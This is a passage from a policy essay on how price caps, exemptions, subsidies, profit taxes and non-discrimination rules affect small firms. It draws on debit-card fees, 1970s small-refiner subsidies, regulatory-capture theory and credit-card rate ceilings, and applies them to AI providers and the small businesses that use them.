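How the new rule sets the fee matters as much to small shops as how high the fee is. Cooley's *District Court Vacates Regulation II's Debit Card Interchange Fee Standard* (2025) describes an already pending Fed proposal to lower the 21 cents to 14.4. On a $2 sale, that would still be twice the fee from before the cap. A fee based on the cost or size of each sale would help these shops more, but the Fed's lawyers have said that setting one for each transaction would be too complicated.

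Some of the Fed's supporters object that a lower cap would not cover banks' costs. America's Credit Unions' *Fed interchange rule challenge heard by appeals court* makes this argument for an industry whose members mostly fall below the cap's threshold. Digital Transactions' opinion article *What the Corner Post Ruling Really Means* predicts instead that exempt issuers would gain business if the cap fell, because capped banks would have less to spend on attracting customers.

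### What a capped AI provider could do

What follows is inference from these two markets, since the proposals to regulate AI developers' prices have not yet produced a cap to study.

A provider could first move charges outside the cap, as the delivery platforms did and as Athey and Scott Morton's model predicts. Suppose a provider charges $15 a job and serves 1,000 small bookkeepers with 50 jobs a month each, plus one national chain with 20,000. A regulator caps the charge at $8. To recover the $7 it loses on each of the 70,000 jobs, the provider charges every customer a monthly access fee of about $490. The chain now pays just over $8 a job, while each small bookkeeper pays nearly $18, more than before the cap. The bookkeepers might still accept, because the AI saves them $20 a job. They would leave if another provider offered a similar model without the fee.

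A provider could also ration access. Selling one more copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing, so the seller profits from every extra customer even at a low capped price. Each use of AI, however, takes computing power. If computing power is short and a large company will pay $12 a job under a private contract that the cap does not cover, the provider earns more by serving that company before a bookkeeper who pays $8 under the cap. Small customers might then face tighter limits or slower answers, or lose access to a cheap plan.

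The debit-card case illustrates another reason low-priced plans are at risk. An AI company may offer students and new businesses a cheap plan because some of them will later become large customers. If a cap limits what large customers pay, the company gains less from offering the cheap plan, so it might raise the plan's price to the legal maximum.

App stores are another close comparison. In 2020, under regulatory pressure, Apple cut its commission to 15% for developers that had earned up to $1 million in the previous year. Li and Wang warn that a platform can make up for a lower commission in other ways, though they did not test whether Apple did.

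AI developers already have the means to do most of this. OpenAI and Anthropic have both set usage limits that rise as a customer spends more, sold faster or guaranteed service at a premium, and charged separately for extras such as web searches. These are ordinary ways to charge for a service and ration limited computing power, and no cap prompted them, so they are not evidence of burden-shifting. But they would make burden-shifting hard to detect, because a provider that tightened its limits after a cap could truthfully say it was short of computing power.

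Researchers could adapt Li and Wang's method of checking the same page every week. They would send identical tasks from small and large accounts before and after a cap, and record the full price, waiting time, refusals and answer quality. They would also need to run the test at a provider without a cap. If small accounts fell behind large ones only at the capped provider, a general shortage of computing power would be unlikely to explain the gap.

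## Exemptions, alternatives and who writes the rules

Legislators who want to protect small firms from a price rule can exempt them, ask them for fewer reports, let high-cost firms charge more, or regulate only the large supplier that small firms depend on. Each addresses different harms that a cap can cause small firms, and none addresses them all.

### Size exemptions

An exemption threshold is a size limit below which a firm does not have to follow all or part of a rule. It removes the firm's own price limit and most of its compliance cost, but it does not change what rivals charge. In the two-firm example, an exempt small firm may charge $86, but it gains nothing if its large rival must sell the same product at $80. By contrast, exempt American banks could keep their higher debit-card fees because shops could not refuse their cards.

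An exemption helps a small firm whose customers will pay extra to stay with it, but it also gives the firm a reason not to grow. Suppose its customers would pay $95 a unit, and the exemption covers firms that sell up to 100,000 units a year. Any firm above that limit must sell everything at $80. With the same costs as before ($684,000 a year for AI and $71.32 a unit), the firm earns about $1.68 million at 100,000 units. Selling one more unit would cut its profit to about $184,000. It would have to sell about 273,000 units at the capped price to earn as much as it did under the limit. Its owner may prefer to stop growing or to sell to a larger rival, and incumbents would then face fewer mid-sized challengers.

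Regulators can soften this effect. The allowance for small American health insurers shrinks gradually between 1,000 and 75,000 customers, so an insurer in that range loses little of it with each extra customer. Hungary based its supermarket threshold on 2023 turnover, so a shop could not escape the 2025 rule by shrinking. But a threshold based on a fixed past year becomes less accurate as firms grow, and it cannot classify firms that opened later.

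The law also has to define what counts as a firm, as Hungary's treatment of franchise chains showed. If AI lets two or three people run a bookkeeping practice, as Fruits and Stout's argument implies, a national chain could more easily split into hundreds of small practices. This is an inference, since no regulator has yet tried to exempt small users of AI from a price cap.

### Lighter reporting and limits based on cost

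Lighter reporting reduces only compliance costs. Under the $86 cap, it could turn the small firm's loss of $3 a unit into a profit of $1. Under the $80 cap, the firm loses $5 a unit even without compliance costs. A firm that files no reports still has to know whether its prices are legal, as small American firms did under Phase II until the 1972 exemption. The regulator also learns less about the firms it excuses from reporting, including whether the cap is driving them out of the market.

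A regulator can account for differences in firms' costs by setting a separate price limit for each firm, or a higher one for a group such as rural shops. It then has to find out why some firms' costs are higher, because a well-run village practice and a badly run city practice may have the same average cost. Like a cost-plus cap, a limit that varies with cost also gives firms less reason to adopt AI. Customers still have to be willing to pay the higher price, so this protection fails in the same markets as a size exemption.

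### Regulating only the bottleneck supplier

A regulator could instead cap what an AI company charges, which would spare the firms that use AI any new paperwork or limit on their own prices. Suppose the $684,000 that each firm pays is far above the AI company's cost of supplying the service, and the regulator halves it. The small firm's average cost falls from $85 to $78.16, so it could make a profit even at a market price of $80. The large firm's average cost falls only from $72 to $71.66. Capping a fixed charge therefore narrows the cost gap between the firms, whereas an exemption or a lighter form does not.

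The provider may recover the money through charges outside the cap, as delivery platforms did, or invest less in its next model, as Goldstein and Salib fear. Capping the supplier also does not limit large users' profits. If the market price stayed at $100, the large firm in the example would earn $28.34 a unit, slightly more than before. Its customers would benefit only if competition brought the price down.

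### A subsidy for small refiners

Governments can also keep high-cost firms in a market with a single price by paying them the difference between their costs and that price. The United States did this for small oil refiners in the 1970s, which is the clearest case of price controls that favoured small firms.

After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, the government held the price of much American crude oil below the price of imports. Refiners with plenty of domestic oil then had a large advantage over refiners that had to import. In November 1974 the government set up the Crude Oil Entitlements Program to share the benefit, as GAO's *Impact on small refiners of the decision to decontrol crude oil prices* (1981) explains. (The GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits government programmes for Congress.)

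An entitlement was the right to refine one barrel of price-controlled oil. Refiners that used more controlled oil than the national average had to buy entitlements from refiners that used less. The price of an entitlement was the difference between the average prices of controlled and uncontrolled oil.

Suppose controlled oil cost $6 a barrel, uncontrolled oil cost $13, and the average refiner used 40% controlled oil. A refiner that used 60% paid an average of $8.80 a barrel and then had to buy entitlements for the extra 20%, which added $1.40. A refiner that used 20% paid $11.60 and received $1.40. Both ended up paying $10.20 a barrel.

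Small refiners received additional entitlements that they could sell, an arrangement known as the small refiner bias. Congress intended it to offset the higher operating and capital costs of small plants. It covered refiners with a total capacity of up to 175,000 barrels a day and gave smaller ones more per barrel. In 1979 the benefit ranged from 6 cents to $1.89 a barrel, with the highest rate going to refiners that processed 10,000 barrels a day or less. At $1.89, a refiner processing 10,000 barrels a day would have collected about $6.9 million a year.

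The subsidy attracted new firms. GAO counted 64 refineries that began operating between 1974 and 1980, all but two with a capacity below 50,000 barrels a day. According to the Energy Information Administration's *The U.S. Petroleum Refining Industry in the 1980's*, the number of refineries rose from 268 at the start of 1973 to 324 at the start of 1981. The agency attributes the construction and reopening of small refineries to the favourable treatment they received.

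Many of the newcomers were poor refineries. Oil & Gas Journal's *Phantom refining capacity* (2005), by a retired editor who had compiled the trade magazine's refinery surveys, describes a plant with a capacity of 2,500 barrels a day that arrived at its site on the back of a truck. At one point, plants making up about 500,000 barrels a day of the new small-plant capacity had no vacuum distillation unit, which separates out heavy oil that can be made into gasoline. In 1980, gasoline made up 34% of small refiners' output and 47% of major refiners' output, according to GAO. Some of that gap reflects legitimate specialities, such as asphalt, and the magazine acknowledges that some small refineries of the period were well designed.

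This is also the best evidence here that a size-based rule can keep firms small. A subsidy that falls with size rewards a company for building a small plant and penalises it for expanding. If a refiner doubled its output and its subsidy per barrel halved, its total subsidy would not change. The refinery counts show that investors built mostly small plants, but not how many existing refiners chose not to grow.

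Support for small refineries did not clearly raise gasoline prices for motorists. *Effects of crude oil price controls, entitlements, and taxes on refined-product prices* concludes that the controls and entitlements together lowered the prices of most refined products, including gasoline. But they increased American dependence on imported crude, partly because refiners received money through the entitlements system for importing oil. The bias toward small refiners was one part of that system, so this result does not show what the bias alone cost customers.

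### What happened when the subsidy ended

President Reagan ended the oil price controls, and the small refiner bias with them, in January 1981. The number of refineries fell from 324 to 258 in two years and to 205 by the start of 1990. According to the Energy Information Administration, the refineries that closed were typically small and independent, processed less than 30,000 barrels a day and could not turn heavy oil into lighter products. Its capacity figures support this. The net loss of 66 refineries in the first two years reduced national capacity by about 1.8 million barrels a day, or roughly 27,000 barrels per refinery, less than half the average American refinery's capacity in 1981. An industry survey counted 134 closures and 32 reopenings between 1981 and 1989 (*API Report Lists Refinery Closings*, Oil & Gas Journal, 1991).

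The end of the subsidy was only one cause. The price of crude nearly tripled between 1978 and 1981, and American oil consumption fell by about a fifth between 1978 and 1983. Large companies closed plants too, including one in Illinois with a capacity of 104,000 barrels a day. A good test would compare subsidised small refineries with unsubsidised ones of similar design, for instance in Canada, as demand fell in both countries.

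Mitchell (1981), in *Protection for Petroleum Refiners?*, argued that the subsidies hid disadvantages of scale and management. He opposed further aid to refiners and reported that some small companies were already lobbying for new protection, including a scheme to share out crude oil during shortages. He also doubted that independents were needed to keep the market competitive, since the four largest refiners processed only 32% of the country's crude in 1978.

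GAO visited seven small refiners soon after the controls ended. Three had received money through the bias, in amounts ranging from $2.8 million in 1980 to about $29.5 million between 1975 and 1980. All seven expected to stay in business, and none wanted the subsidy back, although six favoured some other help, such as tax incentives or a tariff on imported fuel. GAO did not check their answers and warned that the seven could not represent the other 150 or so small refiners. Still, the answers suggest that some of the money went to companies that did not need it.

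The refinery case contradicts the claim that price controls always favour large firms, but it is consistent with the mechanisms behind that claim, because small refiners needed a separate subsidy to overcome their higher costs. Paying small bookkeepers $5 for each set of accounts they complete might similarly keep existing practices open and encourage people to start new ones that could survive only as long as the payment lasted.

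### Why regulators favour some firms

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler explained such favours by arguing that industries usually seek regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He thought an industry with enough political power would generally prefer limits on new competitors to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract newcomers to share it. The 64 new refineries fit this prediction well, which Stigler made three years before the entitlements programme began.

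In Stigler's version of this theory, small firms tend to get more from regulation than their market share would suggest, although critics of price caps often cite the theory as a reason to expect incumbents to benefit. A firm's influence in an unregulated market depends on its share of sales, but politicians also respond to the number of firms and their local support. Stigler's example was the American oil import quotas of 1959, which gave refiners the right to import limited amounts of foreign oil. The smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest 3.8%.

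Stigler's theory became so closely associated with regulatory capture that people often overlook that the phrase does not appear in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

Trucking was one of Stigler's main examples. Interstate haulers needed a federal licence, and the number of licensed carriers fell for decades, even though the freight they carried grew enormously and more than 5,000 applications for new licences arrived each year. A licensed company could add as many trucks as it liked, so limiting licences alone would not have stopped carriers from undercutting one another. Stigler concluded that they also needed regulated rates to earn more than competitive profits. The article's figures cover licences rather than rates, so they do not show how much extra customers paid.

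Stigler also examined limits on the weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing business to trucks. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so competed less with trucks, and where roads were better. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served two or more railway stations could carry up to 7,000 pounds, while one that served a single station, and so did not compete with the railway, could carry up to 14,000.

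ProMarket, a publication that covers competition and regulation, notes that Stigler called this evidence only illustrative. A bigger problem is that much of the regulation of trucking and airlines disappeared in the 1970s and early 1980s. If incumbents control their regulators, it is hard to explain why they lost that protection.

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, makes the theory more flexible. A regulator in Peltzman's model wants political support from customers as well as firms, and chooses a price at which

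support gained from one more dollar of profit = support lost from the price rise that produces it

A regulated price usually ends up between the competitive price and the monopoly price. A regulator can also favour one group of producers at the expense of another, as the small refiner bias did.

Peltzman's model also predicts what happens when costs fall. Take the earlier monopolist, whose customers buy 200,000 units minus 1,000 for each dollar of price, and suppose AI lowers its cost from $90 to $72 a unit. Without regulation, it would cut its price from $145 to $136 and pass on half the saving. Now suppose a regulator values a dollar of the firm's profit as much as two dollars of benefit to customers. The regulator's preferred price falls from $126.67 to $114.67, so customers get $12 of the $18 saving and the firm keeps $6. (Peltzman's own model is more general, because each extra dollar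 to either side wins less support than the one before.)

Lower costs also increase the total gain that a regulator can distribute, which makes regulation more attractive to politicians. Peltzman noted that new regulation had often appeared in industries with fast-growing demand or productivity, such as electricity and telephones in the early twentieth century, but he said the pattern needed a systematic test. If it holds for AI, calls for price rules should be strongest where AI produces the largest savings.

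Import quotas and trucking licences kept prices up. They are good evidence that organised interests can shape regulation, but weak evidence about the effects of a cap, which is meant to bring prices down. Incumbents facing a cap would have reason to lobby for a loose one, or for a licensing requirement alongside it. The licence might help them more than the cap harmed them.

### When a ceiling helps sellers coordinate

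A price cap can raise prices if it gives sellers a common figure to charge. Suppose two large firms with costs of $72 a unit would normally compete the price down to $80, and a regulator sets a cap of $86. Each firm might charge $86 and expect the other to do the same, without any agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion, and they call the shared figure a focal point. The large firms would then earn $14 a unit instead of $8, and a small firm with a cost of $85 would earn $1 a unit instead of losing $5.

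In *Price ceilings as focal points for tacit collusion*, Knittel and Stango (2001) looked for such collusion in the American credit card market of the 1980s. Most card issuers in their sample faced a state limit on interest rates, and well over half charged exactly the limit. This alone is weak evidence of collusion, because issuers that wanted to charge more would also have charged the limit. After accounting for such issuers in their statistical model, Knittel and Stango still found that a significant share of issuers charged the limit when it was not binding.

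Knittel and Stango found more of this coordination where the market was more concentrated or costs were higher, and less where the ceiling was higher or demand was strong. This suggests that a ceiling far above cost is a poor focal point, because each firm has more to gain from undercutting the others. If AI lowered costs while the ceiling stayed the same, coordination might therefore become harder to sustain, although they did not study such a fall in costs.

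The entry results bear directly on small firms. More companies entered where the evidence suggested tacit collusion, and fewer where the ceiling was binding. A loose ceiling therefore seems to have attracted competitors by keeping prices high, while a tight one discouraged them, as Danzon and Chao suspected drug price controls did. In their 2003 journal article, Knittel and Stango report that coordination was common in the early 1980s but became harder to sustain as the card market became national. A cap on bookkeeping prices might work as a focal point for three practices in one town but not for online services that compete nationally.

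A well-chosen cap on credit card rates could still help borrowers. In a model by Raveendranathan, Stefanidis and Sublet, lenders have market power because borrowers who reject an offer have to search for another. The best cap in the model lowers average mark-ups by 5.72 percentage points and cuts the number of offers lenders send out by almost three quarters, which saves on marketing. The International Center for Law & Economics, which opposes card-rate caps, warns that lenders might in practice charge no less than the cap. Whether they do depends on how close the cap is to the rate that competition would produce.

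Even the threat of a cap can affect prices. Stango (2002), in *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market*, studied what happened after members of Congress threatened in November 1991 to cap credit card rates. Rates fell, and the larger and more visible issuers cut theirs most. The share prices of issuers that announced cuts rose, as did those of their rivals, perhaps because investors thought the cuts made a cap less likely. Such a threat puts most of the pressure on large firms and requires no exemption or paperwork for small ones. But it works only while firms believe it, and the lower prices may not last.

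### Taxing the gain

A tax on profits collects part of an AI-enabled profit gain without limiting prices. In the two-firm example, AI raises profit by $18 a unit at the large firm and $5 at the small one when the price is $100. A 50% tax on those gains would collect $9 million from the large firm and $125,000 from the small one. Both would still earn more than they did before AI, so the tax would give the small firm no reason to close.

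The firms' customers, however, would still pay $100, because the price that earns a company the most is the same whether it keeps half of every extra dollar of profit or all of it. If the government returned the $9.1 million to customers, they would receive about $8.69 a unit, compared with the $20 they would save under an $80 cap.

A government would struggle to measure a firm's gain from AI, because it would have to estimate what the firm would have earned without it. A general profit tax avoids that problem but also takes income that has nothing to do with AI. It raises little from AI companies that are losing money, as OpenAI and Anthropic recently were, but a great deal from Nvidia. In the United States, a company can set past losses against future profits, which helps new firms that lose money in their first years.

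### Giving the public a stake

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time tax paid in shares. Companies would hand over half of their equity once their annual AI sales exceeded $200 million, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders' AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026). A company with 100 shares, for example, would issue 100 new ones to the Treasury. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. It would have to pay out 5% of its value each year, or about $350 billion, including more than $1,000 to each American. The bill is unlikely to pass the current Congress, and Sanders does not expect it to.

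The threshold would exempt almost every firm that only uses AI, including ordinary bookkeeping practices. But American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, which opposes the bill, describes the test as $200 million in gross receipts for any company that does business in AI services, data centres or advanced robotics. On that reading, the tax could apply to companies well beyond the leading developers.

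Avi-Yonah explains in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that new companies would become liable for the tax when they reached the threshold. If an AI company is worth ten times its annual sales, its owners would hold shares worth $1.99 billion at sales of $199 million, but only about $1 billion just after sales passed $200 million. They would not recover their earlier wealth until sales reached nearly $400 million. They could avoid the loss by selling the company for cash to a developer that had already paid the tax. Unless the law or merger control prevented such acquisitions, the threshold could help the largest developers absorb their future rivals.

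A public stake would not lower prices directly. The government's representatives on company boards would have to promote goals such as fair competition and worker welfare, even against a company's financial interests, so they might press for lower prices. The American Action Forum worries that public ownership could instead weaken price competition, because a government that owned half of both OpenAI and Anthropic would gain little when one took customers from the other by charging less. The bill forbids using the government's votes to coordinate competitors, but the forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when every representative had the same goals.

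The revenue is also uncertain. Avi-Yonah points out that AI companies do not usually pay dividends, so the government might have to sell shares to raise revenue, which would shrink its stake. He would prefer a "golden share", which carries special control rights, and thinks that utility regulation might eventually be necessary. Such regulation would bring back price controls and the difficulties they cause small firms.

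### Competition policy and non-discrimination rules

Competition policy tries to lower prices by giving customers more choice, for example by blocking mergers or breaking up dominant firms. This does not require a formula for a fair price, but it does not protect small firms from efficient rivals, which can push prices down as far as a cap would. Small firms gain more when competition increases among their suppliers. Antitrust cases are also slow, and Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) argue in *AI Neutrality* that regulators would have to pursue AI developers one at a time.

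Ramzanali and Rajan propose a non-discrimination rule modelled on net neutrality, which required internet providers to treat online traffic alike. Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool relied on Anthropic's Claude models. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days' notice before cutting off most of its direct access. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and the company said it was reserving limited computing capacity for lasting partnerships. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Anthropic also had a competing coding product.

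Under their model law, an AI provider could not unreasonably discriminate between similar customers in price, speed or access, including by favouring its own applications or companies it had invested in. It could not charge customers for switching to another model or use confidential information from a customer's application to compete with that application. It would also have to publish its prices and service policies.

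This would help a small firm that a provider might otherwise cut off or push to the back of the queue. The firm might still not get the same price as a large one, because the law protects "similarly situated" customers and allows different prices for different levels of service. A provider could probably still give a national chain a volume discount that a two-person practice could not get. The rule also has no size threshold, so a new developer offering its first model would have to comply as fully as OpenAI. Published prices would make it easier for small customers to compare providers, but Knittel and Stango's results suggest that they could also help a few dominant providers match one another's prices.

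Equal treatment also does not limit the price itself. In the earlier margin-squeeze example, an AI provider charges independent bookkeepers $22.50 a job, which leaves them no profit. The provider could satisfy the law by billing its own accounting service the same amount. That service would also break even on paper, but the provider would still earn $17.50 on every job from the model. To protect the independents' margin, a regulator would have to limit the $22.50 charge or, as in Jayapal's proposed split, stop the provider from operating in both businesses.
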